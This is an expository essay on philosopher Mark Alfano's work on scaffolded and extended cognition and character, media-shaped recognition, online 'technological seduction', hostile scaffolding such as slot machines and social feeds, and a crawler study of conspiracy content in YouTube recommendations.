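# Mark Alfano on scaffolded cognition and the extended mind in digital environments

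## What does it mean for a mind or a character to extend into its surroundings?

Mark Alfano is a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney who works on moral psychology and on moral and intellectual virtue. He and several co-authors have used theories about where thinking takes place to explain how friends, media, search engines, recommender systems and chatbots shape people's beliefs and character. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. YouTube uses one to suggest videos, and Amazon uses one to suggest products.

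Thinking is *embedded* when it depends heavily on things outside the body that are not part of the mind. A stronger claim is that thinking is *extended*, meaning that outside things make up part of it, as a notebook might for someone whose memory is failing. *Scaffolded* cognition is the wider term for thinking that outside resources support or shape, whether or not they count as part of the mind. These resources, called scaffolds, can be tools, people, institutions or technologies. Alfano applied these ideas to character, meaning the lasting dispositions for which people praise and blame one another. He and Skorburg developed this account most fully in *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses* (2016), a handbook chapter that offers a test for distinguishing embedding from extension.

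### Otto's notebook and the pencil that could add

The debate over whether minds extend into their surroundings goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who hear of an exhibition at a museum. Inga remembers where the museum is and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes to the same place. The entry guides Otto just as memory guides Inga, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook holds part of Otto's belief.

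Clark and Chalmers base this view on the parity principle in *The Extended Mind*. Whatever task a person is doing, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would plainly count as cognitive inside the head. Taken alone, the principle could make the public library part of every reader's mind, a result that philosophers call cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers therefore added conditions, which are listed in *Reclaiming Control* (2022), an article on website tracking. The resource must be reliably available, regularly used and easy to access, and the person must automatically accept what it contains.

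Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that none of this shows that something connected to a mind is part of that mind, since two things can interact closely and still be two things. Alfano and Skorburg repeat their joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Robert Rupert proposed in 2004 that embedding could explain as much without the doubtful claim that these things are part of the mind, and that if so, the more conservative theory should be preferred.

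Supporters of the two views can agree on nearly everything one could observe. Wheeler discusses someone who solves a jigsaw by picking up the pieces and moving them around. Both sides accept that handling the pieces helps, but only supporters of the extended view count the pieces, along with the active neurons, as part of the physical material that does the thinking.

Kim Sterelny thinks the argument over that boundary misses most of what is interesting. *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, by Colombetti and Krueger, sets out his position, which he published in 2010. Beavers build dams and then live in the conditions the dams create, and people do something similar with writing, calendars, watches and computers. Sterelny places such resources on three scales: how much a person trusts the resource, how closely it has been fitted to that person, and how many people share it. Otto's notebook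 is at one extreme, since he trusts it completely and nobody else uses it. Elizabethan actors used a resource far from that extreme. They had little rehearsal and no full script, and followed the play with the help of a chart of its scenes that hung on the stage for the whole company. Sterelny does not deny that minds extend, but he regards extension as a limiting case of scaffolding and any line between a component of the mind and a mere resource as arbitrary.

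Colombetti and Krueger welcome this because it lets both camps get on with studying scaffolds. They doubt that the older dispute can get much beyond one side proposing criteria and the other rejecting them because its intuitions differ. Alfano and Skorburg's chapter proposes such a criterion, so the doubt applies to it.

### Virtue that other people hold up

Alfano came to the subject through a debate in ethics. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition think of a virtue as a stable trait that shows itself across many situations, and many of them add that almost anyone can acquire it with the right upbringing. Around the turn of the century, Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that social psychology counts against this view. Smells, noise, lighting, slight improvements in mood and hints about what others expect seem to predict conduct at least as well as traits do. Alfano extended this argument,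 known as the situationist challenge, to intellectual virtues.

He also suggested a way out, which he calls factitious (artificial) virtue. Someone who lacks generosity of the traditional kind may still act generously, and do so reliably, because she thinks of herself as generous and, more importantly, because her friends and colleagues think so too, expect it of her, and let her know. The situational pressure that usually undermines virtue then supports it. In a 2013 book, Alfano went further and located the virtue in the combination of the person, her social setting and her physical environment.

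That last step is open to Adams and Aizawa's objection, because the friends' expectations may cause the generous acts without being part of any virtue. Alfano and Skorburg concede this and call the earlier model highly speculative.

### A test made of feedback loops

Their repair comes from Orestis Palermos, who in 2014 applied dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time, to the extended mind. Let x stand for the state of a person and y for the state of something else, such as a friend or a website. The chapter puts the idea in words and diagrams, but a pair of equations expresses it compactly:

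x' = f(x; p(y))

y' = g(y; q(x))

Here x' and y' are the rates at which the two states change, and f and g are the laws that govern the change. The parameters, which are the settings under which each law operates, come after the semicolon. The term p(y) means that the second system's state fixes some of the person's settings, and q(x) means that the person's state fixes some of the second system's settings. Coupling is a lasting relation of this kind.

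| Relation | p(y) | q(x) | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere causal contact | does not vary with y | does not vary with x | a mathematician and a pencil | neither view |
| One-way coupling | varies with y | does not vary with x | a plant and the Sun | embedding at most |
| Two-way, unequal | varies a great deal | varies a little | Justin Bieber and Twitter | embedding |
| Two-way, balanced | varies | varies to a similar degree | a fish and its tongue parasite | extension |

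Parameters matter because changing one alters where a system tends to go from then on, whereas a push changes its state only once. A parameter change can do this by creating or destroying *attractors*, the sets of states toward which a system moves and in which it tends to stay. (A *repellor* is a set of states that a system tends to leave, like the top of a hill.) A textbook equation, not one of Alfano and Skorburg's, illustrates this. Let x be a person's leaning, toward candour when positive and evasion when negative, and let x' = x − x³ + p. When p = 0, there are two attractors, at 1 and −1, and a repellor between them at 0, so someone who starts out a little evasive settles into evasion. Now suppose a friend's steady expectation of honesty raises p. Once p passes about 0.385, the evasive attractor vanishes and the person drifts toward candour from any starting point. If the friend leaves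 and p drops back to 0, the evasive attractor returns, but a person who is already candid stays near 1. This example omits q(x), the person's effect on the friend, so it models only one direction of the coupling.

Alfano and Skorburg's example of unequal coupling is the pop singer Justin Bieber. When they wrote, he had over 52 million Twitter followers, roughly 7% of the platform's users. His posts influenced what people on Twitter talked about, and what they talked about influenced his posts, but Alfano and Skorburg judge that Twitter affected him much more than he affected it. If Bieber's influence on Twitter is not enough for his mind or character to extend into it, hardly anyone's influence on a whole platform will be.

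Alfano and Skorburg illustrate balance with *Ceratothoa italica*, a crustacean that enters a fish through the gills, destroys most of its tongue, hooks itself onto the stump and then works as a tongue. The parasite's size and grip help determine what the fish can eat, the fish's circulation feeds the parasite, and nobody could predict what happens to one without tracking the other. Alfano and Skorburg find it plausible to say that the parasite *is* the fish's tongue, and they are not convinced that anything less balanced would be enough for extension.

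Balance does not guarantee benefit, and it does not guarantee thought either, since a tongue that holds prey is not thinking. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, argues that all the standard objections to the extended mind reduce to the lack of a proper criterion for what makes a process cognitive. The feedback test does not provide one. At best it shows that two things form one system, and a separate argument has to show that what the system does counts as thinking or as having a character.

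This standard may also exclude Otto's notebook, the example that started the debate. Alfano and Skorburg admit that it is unclear whether most of the orthodox cases of extension involve balanced coupling. The notebook changes only when Otto writes in it, so it fits poorly with a test designed for two systems that each have their own dynamics.

### Stereotype threat and friendship

The chapter's example of embedded character is stereotype threat, the worry that a poor performance will confirm a bad stereotype about one's group. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white students questions from the verbal part of the GRE, the American exam for graduate admission, and used earlier test scores to adjust for skill. The Black students did worse than the white students when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability, but the gap closed when they described it as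 a problem-solving task. In another experiment, Black students scored lower when they answered a demographic questionnaire before the test rather than after it.

To model stereotype threat, Alfano and Skorburg let y be the level of threat in society, which depends on media, prejudice and institutions, and let x include a student's disposition to do well or badly in exams. Threat lowers scores and low scores reinforce the stereotype, so the influence runs both ways, and underperformance becomes an attractor. But the coupling is unequal because one student's marks barely affect a national stereotype, so the student's intellectual character is embedded in a hostile setting without extending into it. This corrects Alfano's 2014 view, which classed stereotype threat as a case of extension on what the chapter calls intuitive grounds.

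The chapter also assumes that the effect on scores is real and strong, which is now much harder to defend. In a *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) describe eight direct replications, with 1,502 participants in all, of a 2005 study of women taking a mathematics test. The original study found that threat lowered women's scores by 0.82 standard deviations in a sample of 45. Among the 822 women in the replications, the estimated drop was 0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. A commentary, *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, calls this the most rigorous test so far of a typical effect of this kind.

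That result concerns women and mathematics, but the chapter's example is race, for which the evidence is thinner. In *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022) followed the design of earlier experiments in a study at a historically Black university. They varied the reminder of the stereotype and the race and sex of the experimenter, and found that stereotype threat had no effect on performance. A meta-analysis, *Stereotype Lift and Stereotype Threat Effects on Subgroup Mean Differences* (2024), attributes group gaps on cognitive tests largely to causes other than stereotype threat or the corresponding boost for groups that a stereotype favours.

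The psychologist Mary Murphy defends the theory of stereotype threat. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she separates the experience of threat, which she considers nearly universal, from the drop in scores, which she expects only when the worry is active, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's math performance has faded over time while the race effects persist. Early in 2026 she wrote that perhaps the largest test with Black students was still in progress. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, a multi-lab project Murphy co-authored, was designed to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering threat.

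Murphy's distinction may rescue the theory, but it does little to help the chapter, because the chapter's model is about exam performance. If threat does not affect scores, then p(y) is flat and the case does not even count as embedding. The definitions would still hold, but they would need a better example.

Friendship is an example of how a character can extend into its surroundings. Ashley and Azim are best friends who see each other three or four days a week. Each cares whether the other is a good person and whether the other thinks well of them, and each knows this about the other. Ashley has a mental model of Azim that she consults when she deliberates, and she corrects it whenever the real Azim reacts differently. If she starts to behave badly, he nudges her, and he nudges harder if she continues. His confidence in her also makes her believe she can do more, so she attempts more. In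 the theory's terms, what Azim considers good conduct becomes an attractor for Ashley, and what he considers bad becomes a repellor. Ashley influences Azim in all the same ways.

This is a persuasive description of close friendship, but the case is imagined, and the only studies of such loops that Alfano and Skorburg cite concern romantic couples. The account also has a strange consequence, because balanced coupling is symmetrical. If Azim is part of Ashley's character, she is part of his. Nobody wants to say that Otto is part of his notebook, but Alfano and Skorburg seem happy to accept the result for friends, and ask at the end whether it makes us our friends' keepers.

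### One user and a personalised feed

The chapter does not apply its test to recommender systems, so what follows is an inference. *Reclaiming Control* describes collaborative filtering, the common method. The software builds a profile from what a user has bought, rated or viewed, and finds other users whose records overlap. It pools the items those people chose, removes the ones the user has already seen, and recommends the rest. The user clicks on some of them and the cycle starts again, so there is little doubt that this is two-way coupling.

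Whether the influence between user and system is balanced depends on what one takes y to be. If y is the whole system, with its catalogue, its model trained on millions of people and its rule for what to maximise, then one user's clicks make almost no difference. The user is then embedded in the system, as Bieber was in Twitter, but with far less influence over it. If y is only the user's own profile, the user's behaviour determines nearly everything in it. Alfano and Skorburg can hardly object to redrawing the boundary, since they do so themselves when they pick a friend out of the environment, and again when they suggest that in a class of 15 pupils, three Black students who keep up with their classmates might bring the influence of stereotype and student closer to balance. But a profile produces no recommendations until the shared model acts on it, and the company can rewrite that model,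 the law g itself, without any user's involvement, which counts against drawing the boundary so narrowly.

*Extended confirmation bias* (2022), a Cardiff University blog essay, defends the much more generous view that personalisation algorithms are sometimes literally part of a user's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Its example is Nigel, a British student who favours Brexit and wonders whether it will benefit universities. YouTube's software has inferred his leanings from earlier browsing and filters out videos that conflict with them. Nigel then clicks on the agreeable ones from what remains. If he had done all the filtering in his head, everyone would call it confirmation bias, so by parity the software's share counts as his bias too.

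The essay attributes the skew to the whole loop between Nigel and the software, rather than to either alone. This is its answer to the obvious objection that the software merely influences Nigel from outside, especially since its operators help control the filtering. Nigel's clicks partly determine what he is shown, so it isn't plain input, and those clicks are partly a product of earlier recommendations. *Reclaiming Control* makes the same argument about how people read their own and others' minds, borrowing Palermos's example of an astronomer who keeps adjusting a telescope in response to a blur that her own adjustments produced.

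The argument from tangled causes would make too many things part of a mind. It would apply to two chess players, since each move answers a move that answered an earlier one, yet no one thinks an opponent is part of the player's mind. It would also apply to Bieber and Twitter. *Reclaiming Control* cites Alfano and Skorburg among the philosophers for whom continuing feedback loops are enough, and the sentence it quotes does read that way. But later in the same chapter they also require balance, in order to exclude such cases. Clark and Chalmers's older conditions are also hard for a feed to meet, because Otto accepts what his notebook contains, whereas most people scroll past most of what a feed offers. This may be less of a problem in Nigel's case, because a bias works without anyone endorsing it. The parity claim is weaker, because the filter in Nigel's head favours what he believes, while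 the filter on the website favours what keeps him watching. The two would select different videos whenever an infuriating one from the other side would hold him longer.

Much therefore depends on the word "balanced", which is probably not well enough defined for the purpose. Alfano and Skorburg say in a note that balance is a matter of degree, with both clear and borderline cases. That vagueness is tolerable, but a worse problem is that comparing two influences requires a common scale. The pair x' = −x + 0.5y and y' = −y + 0.5x looks perfectly balanced. If the second system is recorded in units a tenth of the size, so that Y = 10y, the pair becomes x' = −x + 0.05Y and Y' = −Y + 5x. One influence now looks a hundred times as strong as the other, although only the units have changed. This hardly matters for two friends, because one can measure candour in both of them in the same way, but a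 person's convictions and a table of predicted clicks have no common unit.

One could fix the definition by asking what share of the variation in each system's later states is due to the other, since shares have no units. An ordinary user and their profile would then be unequal, but in the opposite direction from Bieber and Twitter. The user accounts for most of what happens to the profile, while the profile accounts for little of what happens to a user who also has friends, a job and other sources of news. For someone who gets almost everything from one feed, the two shares might be nearly equal, and the test would then count the profile as part of that person's mind or character, if one accepts the narrow boundary. How often this happens would have to be measured.

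Balance may also be the wrong requirement. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, argues against Sterelny that the most important resources are those that build brains, and that in the development of human emotion they work through scaffolding that is two-way but "disproportionate". If so, some of the most important outside contributions to a mind would fail Alfano and Skorburg's test.

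The stronger label is appealing partly for practical reasons. If the algorithm is part of Nigel, the Cardiff essay suggests, then a company that alters it without his consent does something like brain surgery, and the law of personal assault might protect him. *Reclaiming Control* treats such benefits as reasons to adopt the extended view, but they are reasons to want the view to be true rather than evidence for it. Embedding is enough to explain how a feed affects its user. Heersmink (2021), in *Varieties of Artifacts*, describes personalisation algorithms as nudging people toward particular paths of information, and such a nudge needs only p(y), wherever the user's mind ends.

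## When does a technology that supports thinking begin to harm it?

In 2018 Alfano published two accounts of how outside support for thinking can go wrong. One, with Skorburg, is mainly about the news media. The other, with the philosopher J. Adam Carter and the computer scientist Marc Cheong, is about news sites, search engines and YouTube. Neither account depends on the disputed claim that minds extend beyond the head.

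### What a newspaper leaves out

The *recognition heuristic* is a shortcut for comparing two things when someone recognises only one of them. The person judges the recognised one to be greater on the measure in question, such as a city's population or a university's wealth. The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer defined it in 2002. In *Extended Knowledge, the Recognition Heuristic, and Epistemic Injustice* (2018), Alfano and Skorburg ask what happens when recognition depends on the media.

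The shortcut can work very well. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that Germans were better than Americans at saying which of two large American cities had more people, while Americans tended to do better on German cities. Americans had heard of too many American cities to use the heuristic often. To see how ignorance can help, take some made-up numbers. Suppose that when people recognise only one city of a pair, it is the larger one 80% of the time. When they recognise both, they get 60% right, and when they recognise neither, they guess. Someone who recognises every city then scores 60%. Someone who recognises half of them will know exactly one city in about half the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter, and so scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 67.5%.

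The 80% figure depends on newspapers mentioning big cities more often than small ones. If coverage were so skewed that the recognised city was larger only 40% of the time, the same person would score 47.5%, which is worse than guessing every time.

To look for skewed coverage in *The New York Times*, Alfano and Skorburg counted the articles over a decade that mentioned each city of at least 100,000 people in Germany, Turkey, Argentina, Thailand and Nigeria. They also asked 73 online workers in the United States which city names they recognised. Population and coverage were strongly correlated within Germany (0.83) and within Nigeria (0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.19 when all five countries were pooled. Germany's 81 cities had 172,488 mentions, and Nigeria's 73 had 2,657. Berlin and Lagos account for much of these totals, but even without them a German city averaged about 469 mentions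 and a Nigerian city about 21. An American who has heard of Dresden but not of Kano, in northern Nigeria, would judge Dresden to be larger, although Kano has several times as many people.

Some of the high correlations within countries came from a single dominant city. When Alfano and Skorburg used ranks instead of raw numbers, population and coverage were correlated even worldwide, but German cities still got more coverage than cities of similar rank elsewhere. Alfano and Skorburg did not ask anyone to compare two cities, so the mistaken judgments are a prediction. The prediction is reasonable because Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own participants used the heuristic 90% of the time when it suited the question and 92% of the time when it did not.

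Alfano and Skorburg are concerned more with judgments of importance than with judgments of city size. In what they call the Kardashian Inference, people take something to be important because they have heard of it. In the Darfur Inference, people take something to be unimportant because they have not heard of it. Such errors can be hard to spot in advance. In a draft from the 2016 primaries, Alfano and Skorburg warned that it would very probably be wrong to infer from Donald Trump's heavy coverage that he would win the Republican nomination. He won it, and the coverage may have helped him. They allow for recognition to affect the outcome it is used to predict, since they note in the same draft that few people give to charities they have never heard of.

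Alfano and Skorburg call the heuristic scaffolded, which here has the narrower sense of a position between embedding and extension. People built the media and sometimes influence them, as when someone stages a stunt to get on the news. That influence is weak and unreliable, whereas the media influence their audience almost constantly. The 2016 chapter classed this kind of unequal two-way influence as embedding, so the change is mostly in terminology.

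People may build scaffolds to serve the general good or the interests of a few. Alfano and Skorburg describe scaffolding as a double-edged sword, because relying on it gives people information but also makes them vulnerable. Someone who relies on a phone to store every phone number loses them all if they lose the phone. The risk of relying on the media is harder to see, because people learn from the media what matters as well as what is true, and they can hardly notice when a story is left out.

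People whom the media leave out may also be wronged. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses *epistemic injustice* for wrongs done to people as knowers, as when a prejudiced listener gives a speaker too little credence. Alfano and Skorburg describe a case that requires no prejudiced listener, in which a news outlet does not cover a group with something important to say. Readers who depend on the outlet conclude that a group they have never heard of has nothing worth hearing. Alfano and Skorburg hold that the outlet has in effect silenced the group. They mainly blame the media, but also readers who chose the outlet for its biases. Their data, a count of city names, cannot show that the newspaper ignored anyone with something to say. They leave more informative tests, such as comparing coverage of genocides with the number of people killed, to future research.

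### "I know what you're thinking"

A printed newspaper leaves out the same things for every reader, but a website can also respond to what each reader does. In *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (2018), Alfano, Carter and Cheong ask whether this helps explain how people come to hold extreme views on their own. One of their examples is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. According to prosecutors, he formed his white supremacist beliefs on his own online, without personal contact with others who held them.

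Alfano and colleagues model the process on seduction, which they divide into four steps. The seducer claims to know what the other person is thinking, and that person agrees. The seducer then suggests doing something, and the other person agrees to that as well. The first claim can make itself true, because people often discover what they think by finding that they accept a thought someone attributes to them. Unlike assault, seduction seeks consent, but it can do so by interfering with the person's reasoning. In their account, a website's menu or list of suggestions can play the seducer's role without stating any of this explicitly.

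In *top-down seduction*, designers impose one set of categories on all users. In August 2017, the menu under "The Issues" on the conservative site *The Daily Caller* had only three entries: defense, education and energy. Two clicks took readers from that menu to a story about an army howitzer with "covfefe", President Trump's famous typo, stamped on its gun. Breitbart, another right-wing site, had sections called Big Government, Big Journalism and Big Hollywood. It also had a tag for "Black Crime" but none for crime by people of any other race. People tend to choose from the options in front of them without asking what is missing, so they may come to treat a site's categories as their own.

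Alfano and colleagues also mapped the top tags that three news organisations used in 2016, linking tags that appeared together. They took 200 tags each from Breitbart and the *Huffington Post*, and 100 from NPR, the American public broadcaster. Mexican cartels, Muslim terrorists and the seizure of guns were prominent on Breitbart. The other two sites' tags covered some of the same subjects in less threatening terms, along with others such as online privacy and NASA. The maps are good evidence that these sites sort the news differently, but they don't show that the sorting changed anyone's mind, since people who already associate Mexicans with crime may prefer a site that does so too. Alfano and colleagues think it "highly likely" that this kind of seduction affected some voters in 2016, but they present no data on readers.

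*Bottom-up seduction* works through suggestions that software computes from the behaviour of the user and similar users. Alfano was mainly responsible for drafting this part of the argument, according to the entry for *Technological seduction and self-radicalization* in Britain's 2021 research assessment. The argument relies on the view that reasoning consists of asking and answering questions, with each answer affecting what one asks next. A search engine can supply both the questions and the answers. In the Netherlands in June 2017, Google offered to complete "why are women" as "why are women so mean". Some of the top results for that question claimed that feminism had corrupted women's natural impulses. A user who accepts both the question and the answer has contributed very little to the reasoning.

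In the main illustration, someone who wants to read about alternative energy types "alt" into Google. Google suggests "alt right", and the user becomes curious and runs the search. The top result is an eleven-minute video by *The Atlantic* about the white nationalist Richard Spencer. YouTube then autoplays an Al Jazeera interview with Spencer, followed by a clip of him confronting a hostile audience at a Texas university. A white supremacist account called Demography is Destiny had posted the clip to celebrate him.

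Alfano and colleagues ran these searches themselves, but the user is imaginary, and the path does not fit the four steps very well. Someone who clicks on "alt right" out of curiosity has not agreed that this is what they were thinking. The first two videos are journalism, and nothing in the example takes the viewer from watching to acting. Alfano and colleagues suggest that some participants in the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville went through exactly these steps. They cite an analysis of how YouTube's recommendations connected the American far right, but that analysis cannot show what the people at the rally had watched.

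### Why attractors are not bad in themselves

Feedback can make a pattern of clicks hard to leave. Suppose a user has watched two kinds of video in the ratio 3:2, and the software squares this ratio each time it picks a new batch. If the user watches whatever comes, the ratio becomes 9:4, then 81:16, then 6561:256. In three rounds, the favoured kind has gone from 60% of the user's viewing to 96%. A user who started at 2:3 would move just as fast toward the other kind, so a small early difference can decide which of two attractors a person ends up in. This rule is hypothetical, and whether YouTube behaves at all like it is an empirical question that Alfano later took up.

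It also shows why Alfano and colleagues consider attractors neutral in themselves. If one kind of video were algebra lessons and the other street fights, a user who drifted toward the algebra would have little reason to object. Their own example is a couple who prompt each other until they remember something that neither would have remembered alone. This is also a feedback loop that pulls both people toward a result.

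Something else must therefore make a loop harmful. Alfano and colleagues object to the hateful and misleading content that some paths lead to, and they worry most when the process bypasses critical reasoning. Alfano, Carter and Cheong also consider whether the influence takes the person's own interests into account. They contrast Breitbart, which in their view steers readers regardless of those interests, with the well-meant nudges that some economists recommend, such as enrolling employees in a sensible pension plan by default.

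### Blaming the user, and seduction without a seducer

Femi Richard Omotoyinbo argued in 2014 that in cases of online radicalisation the internet user is the criminal and the Net "a guiltless accomplice". Alfano and colleagues side with Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology who held that artifacts can have politics. In his view, adopting a technology may make some relations between people necessary or impossible, or may suit some political arrangements better than others. Alfano and colleagues do not claim that the internet is the only or main cause of radicalisation.

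Causing something is different from deserving blame for it. Roof is guilty whatever a search engine showed him, and a company can still be at fault for a design that makes such crimes more likely. In *Designed to Seduce*, Tollon (2021) rejects the idea that technology is neutral and appeals to *affordances*, the actions that an object makes available to a person. With autoplay, for example, viewers have to do something to stop, whatever their character. Even if the values involved belong to the company that chose autoplay, as a defender of neutrality could reply, that moves the blame to the designers and not back to the viewers.

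Omotoyinbo's side has a better case against the paper's strongest claim, that almost everyone would need a lot of luck to avoid the attractors of online news. The claim is believable if the attractor is a set of sources the user agrees with, but not if it is white nationalism, since most people who use Google and YouTube never become white nationalists. Something about the users or their circumstances must explain why some do, although *Far-Right Online Radicalization*, a literature review, reports that no specific type of person is vulnerable.

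Seduction also seems to require a seducer who wants something. The designer of a menu could be one, but Alfano and colleagues say that bottom-up seduction may involve nobody's agency except the user's, and they take no position on whether software can be an agent. If the user is the only agent, "seduction" is largely a metaphor, but suggestions can narrow a person's thinking whether or not anyone wants them to.

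It is harder to say who has done wrong when there is no seducer, but people still decide what the software should maximise, and they can find out the effects. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Staff had warned that the company's way of ranking posts promoted those that made people angry, and the company had been slow to respond. Even if nobody at Facebook wanted to make users angry, the company became responsible for the effect once it knew about it and carried on.

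### Scaffolding that works for someone else

Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding* (2023), define harm without mentioning intentions. For them, scaffolding is any external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. It is benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's. They take the idea of hostility, which doesn't require malice, from Sterelny, whose examples include a female firefly that imitates the mating signal of another species and eats the males that respond.

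The main human example is the slot machine. On old mechanical machines, a patient player could estimate the odds by watching the reels. In a design patented in 1984, a random number generator chooses the result and the machine then displays reels to match, so watching the reels no longer reveals the odds. If each of three reels shows 20 positions, one with a jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot appears to be 1 in 8,000 (20³). But if the generator picks from 64 numbers for each reel, and only one corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 262,144 (64³). According to the patent, it is important for players to perceive a better chance of winning than they have.

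Casinos also use methods that don't misrepresent the odds. In 2005 Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each player could lose before giving up. An employee would bring the player vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods such as adding credits directly to the machine.

Timms and Spurrett's reply to the objection that people gamble voluntarily is more precise than anything in the seduction paper. A player may have come for fun and expect to lose some money, but still has to decide repeatedly whether to stop, and the player's interests conflict with the casino's on that decision. The player doesn't need to have any special weakness, because ordinary mammalian learning did not evolve to cope with machines like these.

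Sterelny doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common outside one-to-one dealings. He argued that someone who prints a false map of the underground cannot know who will use it, and so is unlikely to profit. Timms and Spurrett answer that a casino controls the entire setting and tracks each player, and that phones now let apps do something similar almost anywhere.

Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024), in *Digital Slot Machines*, describe social media as hostile attentional scaffolds. Likes and exciting posts arrive at unpredictable intervals, as slot machine payouts do, and an endless feed gives the user no natural place to stop. As evidence that this works against users, they cite a survey in which about 36% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, and another source in which 64% of Facebook users regretted their use. Regret is only a rough guide to a person's interests,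 and most of the teenagers did not say they overused these services. Voinea and colleagues accept that much depends on how a person uses a platform. For them, intention distinguishes a hostile scaffold from an accidentally harmful one, such as a faulty GPS. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the algorithms only look for patterns that increase engagement.

Researchers on *digital vulnerability* study who is open to such treatment. The European Union's AI Act forbids systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Natali Helberger and colleagues argued in 2022 that all users are vulnerable, because companies design the setting in which people choose. Timms and Spurrett's point about ordinary learning supports this broader view. Recommender systems add to companies' advantage over users, because a company can study how users react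 and adjust the system, while users see only the items it has selected.

### Falsehood, bypassed reasoning or someone else's gain

These accounts suggest three possible marks of harm, which give different results when applied to the same cases. The entries below are judgments made for this comparison, and some are debatable.

| Case | Does the person form false beliefs? | Does it bypass reasoning? | Does someone gain at the person's expense? |
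|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coverage of Nigerian cities | yes | largely | not clearly |
| The "Black Crime" tag | probably | probably | perhaps |
| Autoplay leading to a white supremacist account | perhaps | partly | yes, through longer viewing |
| Slot machine reels that misrepresent the odds | yes | partly | yes |
| Casino credits timed to prevent quitting | not necessarily | partly | yes |
| A newspaper subscription that one can cancel only by phone | no | no | yes |
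| A calendar reminder | no | yes | no |

Skipping thought becomes a problem when that thought would have protected the person. It is not always harmful, because most useful scaffolds are meant to spare people some thinking. Falsehood cannot be the general test either, since the casino's credits are real and the subscriber knows what is going on. (*The New York Times* had that cancellation rule in 2018, and Alfano, Carter and Cheong use it as an example of a nudge that benefits the nudger.)

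Someone else's gain is the most promising of the three tests for interface design. Timms (2025), in *All 'Dark patterns' Are 'Hostile patterns'*, proposes hostility as the test for *dark patterns*, interfaces that researchers regard as problematic. But this test misses the harm in Alfano and Skorburg's chapter, where readers are left with a false picture of the world but nobody obviously profits. Timms and Spurrett can accept that, because they never claim that all bad scaffolding is hostile. It seems best to say that scaffolding harms people when it damages their interests, whether by misleading them, cutting short their reasoning or in some other way. Whether anyone gains is a separate question, which matters because a newspaper that notices a gap in its coverage has no strong reason to keep it, whereas a casino has a strong reason to keep its machines as they are.

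This leaves the problem of deciding what a person's interests are. Timms and Spurrett suggest either defending a view of what is good for the person overall or, more simply, asking what would count as success in the task at hand. Breitbart's tags are benign for a reader who wants agreeable stories, but not for one who wants to know who commits crimes and how often. Many readers probably want both, and their clicks would not show which they wanted more.

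## Do recommender systems lead people to extreme beliefs?

Alfano tested the idea of bottom-up seduction on YouTube in 2019. The case of Buckey Wolfe, who killed his brother with a sword that January and told the police he had thought his brother was a lizard, prompted the study. A citizen journalist found that the videos Wolfe had liked on YouTube moved over a few years from music to martial arts, fitness and firearms, and then to far-right politics and conspiracy theories. In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition* (2020), Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues asked whether YouTube's recommendations could lead a viewer along such a route. They do not present Wolfe as typical, and they accept that vulnerable people might become radicalised without YouTube.

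YouTube earned money from advertisements, so it had a reason to keep people watching. It favoured videos that people were likely to watch to the end, and then started another automatically. In 2018 the company said that recommendations drove about 70% of viewing time. Critics suspected that conspiracy theories did well in this system because they hold people's attention.

### Six topics and 117,150 links

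Alfano and his co-authors chose six starting topics. Four of them, martial arts, fitness, firearms and "gurus" (commentators such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro), resembled the interests in Wolfe's history. The team included the other two, natural foods and tiny houses, for contrast. They registered a prediction about which topics would lead to the most conspiracy theories, based on hunches and a few unsystematic searches.

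They then ran a crawler over five weeks in August and September 2019, adapting one written by former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot. Each topic had five search terms. For each term, the crawler took the first five search results, then the top five recommendations from each of those videos, and so on to a depth of five levels. That gives 3,905 links per term (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125) and 117,150 for all thirty terms, with many duplicates because YouTube often recommends the same video in several places.

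There was too much video to watch, so the team selected the 100 most-recommended videos for each topic, ranked by PageRank, which measures how likely someone is to land on an item by following links at random. In dynamical systems terms, the top videos mark the basins of attraction, the regions from which paths lead to an attractor.

Three of the authors rated each video. A video scored 1 if it contained no conspiracy theory and 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence its subject. It scored 3 if it also claimed that those forces systematically distort the evidence about themselves. Alfano and colleagues single out this last kind as hard to correct because a believer can dismiss any contrary evidence as part of the plot. The shares below combine scores of 2 and 3 and leave out videos that were no longer available.

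| Topic | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Share rated conspiratorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurus | joint 1st | 1st | .475 |
| Natural foods | 3rd | 2nd | .115 |
| Firearms | joint 1st | 3rd | .096 |
| Fitness | 5th | 4th | .072 |
| Martial arts | 4th | 5th | .034 |
| Tiny houses | 6th | 6th | .030 |

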